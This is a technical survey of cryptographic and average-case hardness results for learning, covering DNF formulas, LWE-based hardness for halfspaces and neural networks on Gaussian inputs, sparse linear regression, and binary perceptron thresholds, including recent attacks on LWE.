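The equivalence might give a stronger hardness result for DNF formulas than the k-SAT proof does. The formulas in that proof have size more than 2^k, so even the strongest plausible assumption about k-SAT shows only that learners need a quasi-polynomial number of examples, roughly t^(log n) for formulas of size t, while the best known learner takes time exponential in about n^(1/3). Vadhan also showed that learning DNF formulas is equivalent to refuting systems of DNF equations with random right-hand sides, so learning takes exponential time if refutation does.

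Vadhan's theorem is about distribution-free learning because its proof uses boosting, which changes the distribution of the inputs. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, proved an agnostic version. Their refuter must distinguish coin-flip labels from labels that correlate with some function in the class. The number of examples the refuter needs determines how many an efficient agnostic learner needs.

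As Goldberg and colleagues note, this version holds separately for each input distribution, because agnostic boosting can change the labels without changing the inputs. So for Gaussian inputs, agnostic learning is hard exactly when no fast algorithm can detect such a correlation in Gaussian data. Polynomial regression therefore also gives a refuter for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs.

### Local pseudorandom generators

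*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) uses an assumption in which both the target and the constraints are random. The assumption concerns a generator that Goldreich proposed in 2000. The generator has a secret string of n random bits and a public list, each entry of which is k randomly chosen positions in the string. For each entry, it applies a fixed rule to the secret bits at those positions and outputs the result.

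One candidate rule adds some of the k bits modulo 2, then adds the majority value of the others. If the secret is 0110101 and the positions are 2, 5, 1, 3 and 7, the bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first two add to 0 and the majority of the last three is 1, so the output is 1.

Daniely and Vardi assume that for every s there is a fixed k and a rule for which no fast algorithm can distinguish n^s outputs from coin flips with advantage above 1/3. Applebaum and Lovett had shown that suitable rules resist two broad classes of attack, which included all the attacks known at the time.

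In the learning problem, the positions are the input, the output bit is the label and the secret string determines the target. The input has k blocks of n bits, and each block marks a position with a single 0. A DNF formula can compute the label with at most 2^k terms, one for each pattern of secret bits that gives output 1. Since k is fixed, this shows that no fast algorithm can learn DNF formulas if the number of terms may grow, however slowly. It recovers the full DNF result of 2014, and with it the result for intersections of halfspaces.

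So far, the proof builds the inputs, but independent random bits can also produce valid inputs if 0s are rare. If each bit is 0 with probability 1/n, a block has exactly one 0 about 37% of the time, and five blocks all do so about 0.7% of the time. The proof replaces the valid inputs with inputs from the generator, which have the same distribution. It labels every other input 1 and adds terms to the formula that recognise these invalid inputs. The learner then receives independent bits, and learning DNF formulas with n^c terms is hard on this distribution for any constant c > 0.

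With five blocks, a learner that always answers 1 is right more than 99% of the time, so this result applies only to learning with high accuracy. It is consistent with the smoothed-analysis algorithm for DNF formulas, which requires each input bit's probability of being 1 to stay away from 0 and 1. Here that probability approaches 1 as n grows, so long terms are still often true.

Other encodings give hardness on more familiar distributions. In the table, c is any positive constant:

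| Class | Inputs | What no fast learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas with a growing number of terms, or intersections of a growing number of halfspaces | Built by the proof | Beat guessing by 1/n^c |
| DNF formulas with n^c terms, or intersections of n^c halfspaces | Independent bits, nearly all 1 | Reach every small error |
| Circuits of depth 3 and size n^c | Uniform bits | Beat guessing by a constant |
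| Finite automata with n^c states | Uniform bits | Beat guessing by 1/n^c |
| Neural networks of depth 3 with n^c hidden units | Gaussian | Reach every small squared error |

The result on automata settled a question that Pitt asked in 1989, assuming that the generators exist. Random data do not make the classes with uniform or Gaussian inputs easy to learn, since these classes are hard under an input distribution that is fixed and known in advance, with a target made random by the secret string.

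Daniely and Vardi show that distribution-free learners need time at least n^(βK), for some constant β, to learn intersections of a fixed number K of halfspaces. The result requires the stronger assumption that the candidate rule itself is secure, and the proof again constructs the inputs.

None of these results shows that DNF formulas are hard to learn on uniform inputs. Servedio describes a simpler problem that a polynomial-time learner for this case would also have to solve, which is learning a function that depends on only k unknown bits out of n. Polynomial-size DNF formulas can express every such function when k is log n, but the best algorithm in Servedio's survey takes time about n^(0.6k).

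## Hardness from lattice problems under Gaussian data

Hardness results for learning based on random k-SAT or local pseudorandom generators assume that some random instances are hard. Results based on lattice problems need only the weaker assumption that these problems are hard in the worst case. This assumption implies that certain problems about random data are also hard, including fitting a halfspace to Gaussian inputs with imperfect labels.

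### From the worst lattice to random equations

A lattice is the set of all sums of integer multiples of some basis vectors. It can contain nonzero vectors much shorter than those in the basis. For example, the lattice in the plane with basis (7, 10) and (9, 13) contains 13·(7, 10) − 10·(9, 13) = (1, 0). Short vectors are easy to find in the plane, but in n dimensions the best known algorithms take time exponential in n, even to find a vector whose length is within a polynomial factor of the shortest nonzero length.

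This section uses two versions of this problem, each with an approximation factor α. In the gap shortest vector problem (GapSVP), we are given a lattice and a length r and must decide whether the shortest nonzero vector has length at most r or more than αr. In the shortest independent vector problem (SIVP), we are given an n-dimensional lattice and must find n linearly independent lattice vectors whose maximum length is at most α times the smallest possible. Both problems get easier as α grows.

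Learning with errors (LWE) resembles parity with noise, but it uses arithmetic modulo a number q larger than 2. Each example consists of a uniformly random vector x and the label ⟨s, x⟩ + e modulo q, where s is a secret vector and e is a small random error. With q = 17, s = (3, 5) and x = (4, 9), the inner product is 57, which is 6 modulo 17, so an error of 1 gives the label 7. The task is to distinguish such examples from examples with uniformly random labels.

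Regev proved in 2005 that a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice, with some polynomial approximation factor α. The reduction starts with long random vectors from the given lattice, which are easy to generate. Their coefficients modulo q are almost uniform even for the hardest lattices, so the LWE solver receives typical random equations. A quantum step then uses the solver's answers to produce shorter random vectors, and repeating the process eventually gives short ones. Peikert later found a classical reduction for some parameters. No comparable reduction from a standard worst-case problem is known for parity with noise.

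This does not make LWE NP-hard. According to *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024), GapSVP is NP-hard for approximation factors just short of polynomial, assuming that NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms. The reductions to LWE need larger factors, such as n^1.5, and complexity theorists do not believe that GapSVP is NP-hard at those factors. Aharonov and Regev showed that once the factor α reaches about √n, "yes" and "no" answers both have short certificates, so NP-hardness would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Lattice problems therefore do not get around the 2008 barrier, which concerns reductions from NP-complete problems. They are thought to be hard because nobody has found a fast algorithm for them.

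### Intersections of halfspaces

Klivans and Sherstov (2006), in *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, gave the first hardness result for improper learning of intersections of halfspaces. Like Kearns and Valiant, they treated decryption as the target function.

In Regev's LWE-based cryptosystem, the private key is the secret s, the public key is a list of LWE examples, and arithmetic is modulo a prime p between n² and 2n². To encrypt the bit 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the examples to get a pair (a, b). To encrypt 1, the sender also adds about p/2 to b. The owner of the key computes v = b − ⟨a, s⟩, which leaves only the accumulated errors and any added p/2. The message was 0 if v is close to 0 modulo p, and 1 if v is close to p/2.

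The message is therefore 0 exactly when v avoids a list of intervals, one around each halfway point. With n = 10 and p = 101, there are about 1,000 such intervals. Avoiding the interval from l to u means that

(v − l)(v − u) > 0

which is a quadratic condition on the encrypted message. If we add a new variable for each product of two old ones, every quadratic condition becomes a halfspace, and decryption becomes an intersection of polynomially many halfspaces. Adding irrelevant variables then makes the number of halfspaces a small power of the dimension.

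For any constant ε > 0, a fast learner for intersections of n^ε halfspaces would give a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems with α around n^1.5. Under stronger lattice assumptions, Klivans and Sherstov reduce the number of halfspaces to a power of log n. Later results based on k-SAT and pseudorandom generators need even fewer halfspaces, but they assume average-case hardness. None of these results apply to Gaussian data, because the proofs all use inputs with a special structure. In Klivans and Sherstov's proof, the inputs are encrypted messages with their products attached.

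### Stripes in Gaussian data

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced a version of LWE in 2021 whose inputs are Gaussian. In continuous LWE, there is a hidden unit vector w, and each Gaussian input x comes with the number

z = ⟨w, x⟩ + noise, modulo T

for some small period T. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is uniform between 0 and T and independent of x. With T of order 1/√n and noise that is smaller by a polynomial factor, a fast algorithm for this task would give a fast quantum algorithm for worst-case GapSVP and SIVP. (Lattice problems also give hardness results for perceptrons and sparse regression.)

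Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan found a direct reduction from LWE in 2022. Dividing an LWE input by q gives a vector u whose entries are nearly uniform between 0 and 1. A Gaussian variable with large enough variance has an almost uniform fractional part, so for each u we can draw a Gaussian vector x with the same fractional parts. If the secret s has integer entries, ⟨s, x⟩ and ⟨s, u⟩ are equal modulo 1, so the label for u is also correct for x.

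The problem becomes one of classification if y = 1 when z is at most T/2 and y = −1 otherwise. If there is a secret, the labels form stripes perpendicular to w, each of width T/2, with slightly blurred edges. If there is no secret, each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the input.

The halfspace ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 0 predicts striped labels slightly better than guessing. On its positive side, the stripes alternate between 1 and −1, starting with 1 at the boundary. Each stripe of 1s is closer to the origin than the stripe of −1s that follows it, and the Gaussian density falls with distance, so slightly more than half of the points on this side have label 1. On the other side, −1 has the same small majority. If the noise is negligible, the halfspace is right with probability about 1/2 + T/10, which is 51% for T = 0.1, whereas no predictor does better than 50% when the labels are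 fresh coin flips.

An agnostic learner for halfspaces can therefore detect the secret:

1. Convert each z to a label of 1 or −1.
2. Run the learner with ε = T/20.
3. Test its hypothesis on fresh examples, and answer "secret" if its error is noticeably below 1/2.

For T = 0.1, the best halfspace has error at most about 49%, so the learner's error is at most about 49.5%. A few hundred thousand fresh examples are enough to distinguish that from 50%.

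The learner may output any program, so the argument covers improper learning. The input distribution is fixed and known, and an efficient process generates the labels. Choosing the hidden direction w at random makes the problem no easier than the worst case, because randomly rotating the inputs turns any w into a random one.

### Lower bounds and known running times

*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) uses these stripes with a period of order 1/√n. If the lattice problems take nearly exponential time, so does learning a halfspace on Gaussian inputs to error opt + ε, where ε is around 1/√n. Proving hardness for much larger ε requires wider stripes.

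Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, obtained wider stripes by using LWE secrets with only k nonzero entries, each 1 or −1. The stripes widen as the secret vector gets shorter, and here T is of order 1/√(k log n). But a sparse secret is easier to find, so the proof needs a stronger assumption. It assumes that, for a modulus polynomial in n and errors of typical size √n, no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(O(n^β)) for any β < 1, even if it gets that many examples and only has to beat guessing by 2^(−O(n^β)).

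On this assumption, if ε is at most 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) for some constant c > 0, the learner needs time at least

n^(Ω(1/(ε√log n)^a)), for every constant a < 2

until this bound reaches 2^(n^0.99). Polynomial regression takes time n^(O(1/ε²)), so the exponents nearly match when ε is small:

| Accuracy ε | Polynomial regression | Lower bound from the LWE assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Polynomial | None |
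| 1/√log n | n^(O(log n)) | None |
| 1/log n | n^(O(log² n)) | n^((log n)^b) for every b < 1 |
| n^(−1/4) | n^(O(√n)) | n^(n^b) for every b < 1/2 |

A polynomial-time learner might still exist when ε shrinks to 0 more slowly than 1/√log n. Before this work, the best lower bound against all algorithms was n^(Ω(log(1/ε))), which Klivans and Kothari derived from noisy parities on a few variables. Known algorithms solve those instances in time close to this bound, so a stronger bound needed a different source of hardness.

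The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses two halfspaces with parallel boundaries, at T/6 and T/3 from the origin. One predicts 1 beyond the nearer boundary, and the other predicts 1 on the origin's side of the farther boundary. Between the boundaries both predict 1 and are nearly always right, because that strip lies inside a stripe of 1s. Everywhere else they disagree, so exactly one is right. Their error rates therefore sum to less than 1, so at least one of them does better than random guessing.

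Neither boundary passes through the origin, so the theorem left open whether halfspaces through the origin are easier. Huang and Juba showed that they are not, by proving that the halfspace with normal w has an advantage proportional to T. They write the stripes as a square wave and use its Fourier series to show that the advantage survives small noise. So if LWE needs nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time learner reaches error

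opt + 1/(log n)^(1/2+c)

for any constant c > 0, even for halfspaces through the origin. Their method also covers auditing a classifier for fairness, where the task is to find a halfspace of the population that receives positive decisions unusually often or rarely. If the best such halfspace has unfairness u, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee finding one with unfairness u/n^c, for any constant c.

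The stripes also make exact ERM over halfspaces hard on typical Gaussian data. For a period of order 1/√n, a number of examples proportional to n² brings every halfspace's empirical risk close enough to its true risk that the best-fitting one has true error noticeably below 1/2. An algorithm that found this halfspace on typical datasets would solve continuous LWE. Therefore, if worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum algorithms, random inputs make approximate ERM over halfspaces easy for any constant error ε, but exact ERM remains hard.

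### How much the Gaussian bounds cover

Tiegel notes that in all known lower bounds for Gaussian inputs, the best halfspace has error close to 1/2. These bounds show that a very weak signal is hard to detect, but not that it is hard to reduce the error from 3% to 1% when some halfspace achieves 1%. They are also consistent with the fast algorithms that reach error O(opt), because that guarantee is trivial when opt is near 1/2.

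When the inputs need not be Gaussian, Tiegel proves hardness even as opt tends to 0. The construction keeps only the points near the centres of the stripes, leaving gaps between them. A polynomial with one root in each gap then labels all but the outermost stripes correctly. Turning every product of coordinates into a new variable makes this polynomial a halfspace in a much larger space. If the lattice problems are hard enough, no fast learner beats guessing by 1/n^c for any constant c, although some halfspace is right on nearly all the data. Daniely had reached much the same conclusion from random k-XOR, also using inputs that are far from Gaussian.

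On Gaussian inputs, polynomials can also match the innermost stripes. Tiegel uses this to prove a lower bound for degree-k threshold functions with an exponent of about (k/ε)^(2−β) for any β > 0, up to logarithmic factors. The best known algorithm at the time had an exponent of k²/ε⁴, and the newer bound by Pesenti and colleagues nearly closes that gap.

Diakonikolas and colleagues apply the stripes to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, u) used in most neural networks. Fitting a single ReLU to Gaussian inputs with arbitrary bounded labels takes time n^(poly(1/ε)) by known methods, and they prove a lower bound of the same general form. A ReLU has no jump, so it follows the stripes less closely than a halfspace does. Its correlation with the labels is of order T² instead of T, which weakens the lower bound.

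### Neural networks

Halfspaces on Gaussian inputs can be hard to learn only when the labels are imperfect, because linear programming solves the realisable case. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that small ReLU networks with two hidden layers can be hard to learn even without label noise.

The starting point is learning with rounding (LWR), in which rounding replaces random errors, so the labels look noisy but are a fixed function of the input. For example, if ⟨w, x⟩ is 37 modulo 100, dividing by 100 and rounding to the nearest tenth gives the label 0.4.

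The inputs of LWR are whole numbers, so the proof has to convert them to Gaussian ones. It converts a bit by drawing the absolute value of a Gaussian number at random and making it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The signs of the resulting Gaussian vector give back the bits. For numbers modulo q, the same method works with q intervals of equal probability, one for each value.

But a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from one interval to the next. Daniely and Vardi had solved this problem with a network whose output shrinks to 0 when any coordinate is near a boundary. The reduction has access to the coordinates, so it can shrink the labels in the same way. Daniely and Vardi's method adds two hidden layers to the original function. The method of Chen and colleagues adds only one, because an LWR label depends on a single whole number with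 polynomially many possible values.

If LWR has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, no polynomial-time learner can reach every squared error of the form 1/n^c. This assumption is less secure than the assumption that LWE is hard, because the known reduction from LWE to LWR requires q to be larger than the number of examples, while a learner may use any polynomial number of them.

With a little noise, one hidden layer is enough to make learning hard. Li and colleagues replace the stripes with a zigzag function of ⟨w, x⟩, which a network can reproduce exactly over a bounded range using about one unit per corner. Gaussian values rarely exceed a multiple of √log n, so slightly more than √(n log n) units are enough for a period of order 1/√n. Predicting even slightly better than a constant is then as hard as continuous LWE.

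| Hidden layers | Noise in the labels | Polynomial-time learning on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single unit) | None | Possible |
| One | None | Open for general networks |
| One | Small Gaussian noise | Impossible if GapSVP is hard for quantum algorithms |
| Two | None | Impossible if LWR has no quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| Three | None | Impossible if suitable local pseudorandom generators exist |

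Chen and colleagues also show that if LWE itself is hard, then networks of some larger constant depth are hard to learn, even if the learner can ask for the label of any input.

### Attacks on LWE up to late 2026

The best known attacks on LWE at the error sizes these proofs use take exponential time. According to heuristic estimates in *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026), finding short vectors in n dimensions takes about 2^(0.292n) steps on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.257n) on a quantum one.

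LWE is easier when the errors are very small. If every error is 0 or 1, Arora and Ge's method finds the secret in polynomial time from a number of examples proportional to n². *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) gives an algorithm for errors that may grow with n, but more slowly than any power of n. The algorithm combines equations in stages so that the secret's contribution nearly cancels. This works only if the combined errors stay small. The algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/ln ln n)) and needs only slightly more than n examples.

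This does not contradict the assumption behind the halfspace results, because the errors there have size √n, and 2^(n/ln ln n) is larger than 2^(n^β) for every β < 1 once n is large.

Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, used language models to help extend similar methods to problem families related to seven proposed encryption and signature schemes. These algorithms also need small errors and do not reduce the security of the schemes at their current sizes.

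Two claims of fast quantum attacks have failed. In April 2024, Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters, then withdrew the claim on 18 April after Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error. In August 2026, Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would also have given one for LWE with some parameters. Within two weeks, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that the procedure discards information it needs, and checked their main bound in Lean. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that Simon's October reply does not remove the obstacle.

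A result that Anthropic shared with cryptographers in November 2026 is more serious for cryptography. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) describes it as a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices. The algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes encryption with these lattices more efficient. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. The learning results above use unstructured LWE, in which every input is drawn independently, so the new algorithm does not affect them.

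A fast quantum algorithm for unstructured LWE would make Regev's reduction useless as evidence of hardness, because the reduction turns an LWE solver into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The algorithm would not produce a fast learner for ordinary computers, and Peikert's classical reduction would still support the hardness of LWE for some parameters.

If a faster classical algorithm solved LWE in time 2^(√n), for example, the lower bound at accuracy 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) would no longer be justified. The result for ε of order 1/√n is more robust, because it rules out polynomial-time learners assuming only that worst-case lattice problems have no polynomial-time quantum algorithm.

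## Fitting problems analysed on random instances

Hardness results based on lattice problems limit how accurately a fast algorithm can fit a halfspace to Gaussian data, but they don't establish how many random examples make a given fitting problem easy or hard. Researchers have worked this out in detail for two ERM problems, sparse linear regression and the binary perceptron, partly by proof and partly by calculation and simulation.

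### Ten features among ten thousand

Suppose a study measures 10,000 genes in each patient, and only ten of them affect the outcome. In sparse linear regression, each example has p real inputs, called features, and a real label

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₚxₚ + noise

where at most k of the coefficients are nonzero. ERM here means finding the k features, and their coefficients, that give the lowest average squared error. Natarajan proved in 1995 that this problem is NP-hard. With p = 10,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of features to choose from. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (2021) shows that on worst-case data, under conjectures from fine-grained complexity and the geometry of numbers, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all of them.

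The Lasso avoids the search by minimising

average squared error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₚ|)

for some λ > 0. This function is convex, so it is easy to minimise. The penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which means that a feature's coefficient stays exactly zero unless the feature is correlated strongly enough with the error that the other features leave unexplained.

When the inputs are independent Gaussians and the nonzero coefficients stand out clearly from the noise, the Lasso finds exactly the right features from a small number of examples. Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, located the threshold at about

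2k·ln(p − k) + k + 1

examples. With noticeably more, the Lasso almost always succeeds, and with noticeably fewer it almost always fails. For ten genes among 10,000, the first term is about 184 and the total is 195. Doubling the number of genes multiplies the number of possible sets by about 1,000, but adds only 14 examples to the threshold.

Random inputs make fitting easier because irrelevant features rarely resemble relevant ones, which is not true of the hard datasets in NP-hardness proofs. Over 195 examples, two independent features typically have a sample correlation of about 0.07 in absolute value, and the largest of 10,000 such correlations is only about 0.3.

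### Correlated features

Exhaustive search would work even if the features resembled each other. The m labels are Xθ* + w, where X is the matrix of inputs, θ* is the vector of true coefficients and w is the vector of noise. The true predictions Xθ* are at distance ‖w‖ from the labels, and the predictions of the best k-feature fit are at least as close. The two sets of predictions are therefore within 2‖w‖ of each other, so their mean squared difference is at most 4‖w‖²/m for any X.

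The guarantee for the Lasso does depend on X. For a version of the Lasso, *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) gives an error bound that is larger by a factor of order k²/ζ², where ζ is small when some combination of a few features nearly cancels out. If two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.999, their difference has variance 0.002, compared with 2 for independent features, so moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the predictions. For independent Gaussian inputs and enough examples, ζ is at least a constant.

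Random inputs can still have this problem. According to *Distributional Hardness Against Preconditioned Lasso via Erasure-Robust Designs* (2022), all known polynomial-time algorithms for Gaussian inputs need either strong assumptions about the correlations or a number of examples proportional to p. In the gene study, the second option would mean something like 10,000 patients instead of 195. But for some strongly correlated inputs, transforming the features first can restore the Lasso's accuracy.

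Gupte and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can handle all such correlations. They start from a lattice problem in which the secret z is a string of d signs, each 1 or −1. We are given a basis matrix B and the vector t = Bz + e, where e is a small error, and must find z. The reduction turns the search for signs into a search for features:

1. Cut z into k blocks. With d = 20 and k = 4, each block has five signs and 32 possible values.
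2. Create one feature for each possible value of each block, which makes 128 features. A coefficient vector with a single 1 in each block then spells out z.
3. Make each example by adding up the d equations in t = Bz + e with random Gaussian multipliers. The inputs are then Gaussian, with correlations that depend on B.
4. Add k fixed examples that require the coefficients in each block to sum to 1.

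A sparse solution has only k nonzero coefficients for k blocks, so by step 4 each block has exactly one, which must equal 1. The solution therefore gives the signs.

Babai's standard simple method for the lattice problem computes B⁻¹t and rounds each entry. It works if B is well conditioned, meaning that B⁻¹ does not magnify the error too much. Badly conditioned bases produce strongly correlated features, and Gupte and colleagues summarise the connection as "if you beat Lasso, you beat Babai". If the lattice problem comes from LWE, an efficient program can generate regression data that are hard to fit, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The examples still determine the true coefficients, so the obstacle is computing time.

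An NP-hardness result from 2014 also used a fixed matrix of inputs, with a distribution over the coefficients. But no one knows an efficient way to sample those coefficients, and Gupte and colleagues point out that finding one would give a worst-case to average-case reduction for NP. The lattice result avoids this problem by starting from a stronger assumption, though its inputs are not entirely random because k of the examples are fixed.

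Gupte and colleagues also prove hardness when the inputs, apart from the k fixed examples, are independent Gaussians and there are too few examples to determine the coefficients. Many sparse vectors then fit the data, but finding any of them is hard if worst-case lattice problems are hard. With more examples, the Lasso would solve the problem, so a larger dataset can be easier to fit than a smaller one from the same source.

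### A perceptron with binary weights

A binary perceptron is a halfspace through the origin whose n weights are each 1 or −1. It predicts the sign of w·x, where w is the weight vector and x is the input. In the most studied random version, the task is to find weights that fit all m = αn examples, where α is the number of examples per weight. The inputs are independent Gaussians, and the labels are coin flips.

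Any given choice of weights fits all the labels with probability 2^(−m), so the expected number of solutions is 2^(n−m). Solutions therefore almost never exist when α is above 1, but the true threshold is lower. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the expected number of solutions is 2^100, yet a typical dataset has none. The average is high because a few datasets have enormous numbers of solutions.

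Krauth and Mézard calculated a threshold of about 0.833 in 1989, using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. Ding and Sun (*Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, 2018) proved that solutions exist below it, and Huang (*Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, 2024) proved that none exist above it. Each proof assumed a numerical condition on an explicit function. Shmalo (*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, 2026) verified both conditions with computer-assisted proofs, which puts the threshold between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

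If the weights could be any real numbers, the threshold would be 2, and linear programming would find a solution whenever one existed. With binary weights, known algorithms fail at values of α well below the point where solutions stop existing. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) reports that in simulations, belief propagation, which repeatedly revises an estimate of each weight, succeeds up to about α = 0.74. The proven limits are much lower. Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that a fast algorithm works up to α = 0.005, and Li, Schramm and Zhou raised this to 0.1.

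### Choosing one weight at a time

In *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, Jo and Lee (2026) more than tripled that figure, to 0.327, with an algorithm that sets the weights one by one and never changes them. Reversing the signs of the inputs in every example with label −1 means that each example needs a positive total w·x. The algorithm must choose each weight wᵢ after seeing the i-th input of every example but before seeing any later inputs.

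A simple rule sets each weight by majority vote, making wᵢ positive if the i-th inputs add up to a positive number across the examples. Each choice raises every example's total a little on average. Once all the weights are set, the totals divided by √n are roughly Gaussian with variance 1 and mean √(2/(πα)). For α = 0.3 the mean is about 1.46, so about 7% of the examples have a negative total.

Getting the last 7% right requires pushing harder on the examples that are falling behind. But choosing the better of a weight's two signs gains only √(2/π), about 0.8, on average in any chosen direction in the m-dimensional space of totals, so pushing harder on some examples means pushing less on others. Jo and Lee reduce the problem of how best to divide this effort to a control problem for a single randomly moving particle. They show that its solution gives the exact threshold for online algorithms,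 the name for algorithms of this kind. The threshold lies between 0.3274 and 0.3667. Above it, no online algorithm succeeds reliably, even with unlimited computing time, because it has to fix each weight without seeing the rest of the data.

How far algorithms fall short also depends on the margin required. Suppose each total must be at least κ√n. When κ is large and positive, the online threshold and the threshold for solutions to exist are both close to 2/(πκ²), so there is almost no gap. When κ is very negative, examples can be on the wrong side by a wide margin, and the highest ratio at which solutions exist is larger, by a factor of order κ², than the highest ratio any fast algorithm has been proven to reach.

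### Isolated solutions

NP-hardness does not explain why algorithms stop short of the threshold. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) illustrates this with cliques, groups of nodes in a graph that are all linked to each other. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find a clique within a factor N^(1−δ) of the largest in every graph with N nodes, for any constant δ between 0 and 1. In a typical random graph, a very simple algorithm comes within a factor of about 2. The worst-case theorem does not explain why nobody has found a fast algorithm that improves on that factor.

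Researchers have looked for an explanation in how the solutions are arranged. For the binary perceptron at any ratio α > 0, almost every solution is isolated, meaning that the nearest other solution differs from it in a constant fraction of the weights. Kim and Roche's algorithm had already shown that the problem is not hard at every ratio, but some physicists concluded that it was, because an algorithm that improves its weights step by step would seem to have no way of approaching an isolated solution.

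The accepted explanation is that algorithms find solutions in large connected clusters, which contain an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. Within a cluster, one can move between solutions by changing a few weights at a time. In *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, Li and Schoenbach (2026) proved the part of this explanation that concerns online algorithms, showing that the chance that such an algorithm outputs an isolated solution goes to zero as n grows.

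Li and Schoenbach's argument starts when only the last few weights are left to choose. Any two completions that both gave solutions would be close together, so neither would be isolated. At most one completion can therefore be an isolated solution, and to find it the algorithm would have to get every remaining sign right without seeing the later inputs. Li and Schoenbach show that this almost never happens. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had proved a weaker bound for stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change slightly. They showed that such algorithms succeed with probability at most about 0.84.

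The difficulty of finding a typical solution is thus a poor guide to the difficulty of finding any solution.

### The overlap gap property

A better explanation for hardness has to cover all solutions, including rare ones. A problem has the overlap gap property if every pair of solutions is either close together or far apart, with no pair at an intermediate distance. To rule out stable algorithms, the gap must also hold between solutions to different but related datasets.

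Suppose a perceptron has 1,000 weights, and no two solutions differ in 100 to 300 of them. We replace the examples in a random dataset one at a time until none of the originals remain. After each replacement, we run a stable algorithm, whose output changes by at most 20 weights each time. The first and last datasets are unrelated, so if the algorithm solves both, its two outputs will typically differ in about 500 weights. But because the output changes by at most 20 weights at a time, its distance from the first output must pass through the range from 100 to 300 on the way to 500, and an output in that range cannot be a solution.

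Versions of the property that compare several solutions at once give stronger results. In *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026) use non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to estimate that the gap appears at about α = 0.784 for random labels. They regard this estimate as an upper bound, so the true value may be lower. The estimate is a little above the 0.74 that belief propagation reaches in simulations.

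Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, used a refined form of the property to determine exactly how well a large class of stable algorithms can do on perceptron problems. The class includes many gradient-based and message-passing methods. The answer is again the solution of a control problem, but nobody has yet computed its value for perfectly fitting a binary perceptron. Li and Schoenbach expect this value to be higher than the ratio that Jo and Lee's algorithm reaches.

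The overlap gap property does not rule out all efficient algorithms in general, although *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) reports a conjecture that it does. Random k-XOR equations have the property, but Gaussian elimination solves them efficiently. Exceptions don't require special algebraic structure. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) showed that finding the shortest path in a random graph, which can also be done efficiently, has the property too. The gap above 0.784 is therefore strong evidence that the methods people normally use to fit perceptrons fail there, but it does not prove that fitting is hard.

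### Symmetric perceptrons and lattices

Gamarnik wrote that a reduction from worst-case problems would provide "the most compelling evidence of hardness" for such random problems. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, found one for the symmetric binary perceptron, in which the weights must satisfy

|w·x| ≤ κ√n

for every example. A random choice of weights gives |w·x| of about √n, so the problem gets harder as κ shrinks.

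With n weights and m examples, solutions exist down to κ of about 2^(−n/m), but the best fast algorithms reach only about √(m/n). For 10,000 weights per example, ignoring constants, these values are 2^(−10,000) and 0.01. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that these algorithms are close to the best possible if worst-case lattice problems are hard to approximate to within polynomial factors. Under that assumption, no fast algorithm reaches κ = (m/n)^(1/2+ε) for any constant ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.004 in the same example. The result covers all efficient algorithms, including those that are not stable.

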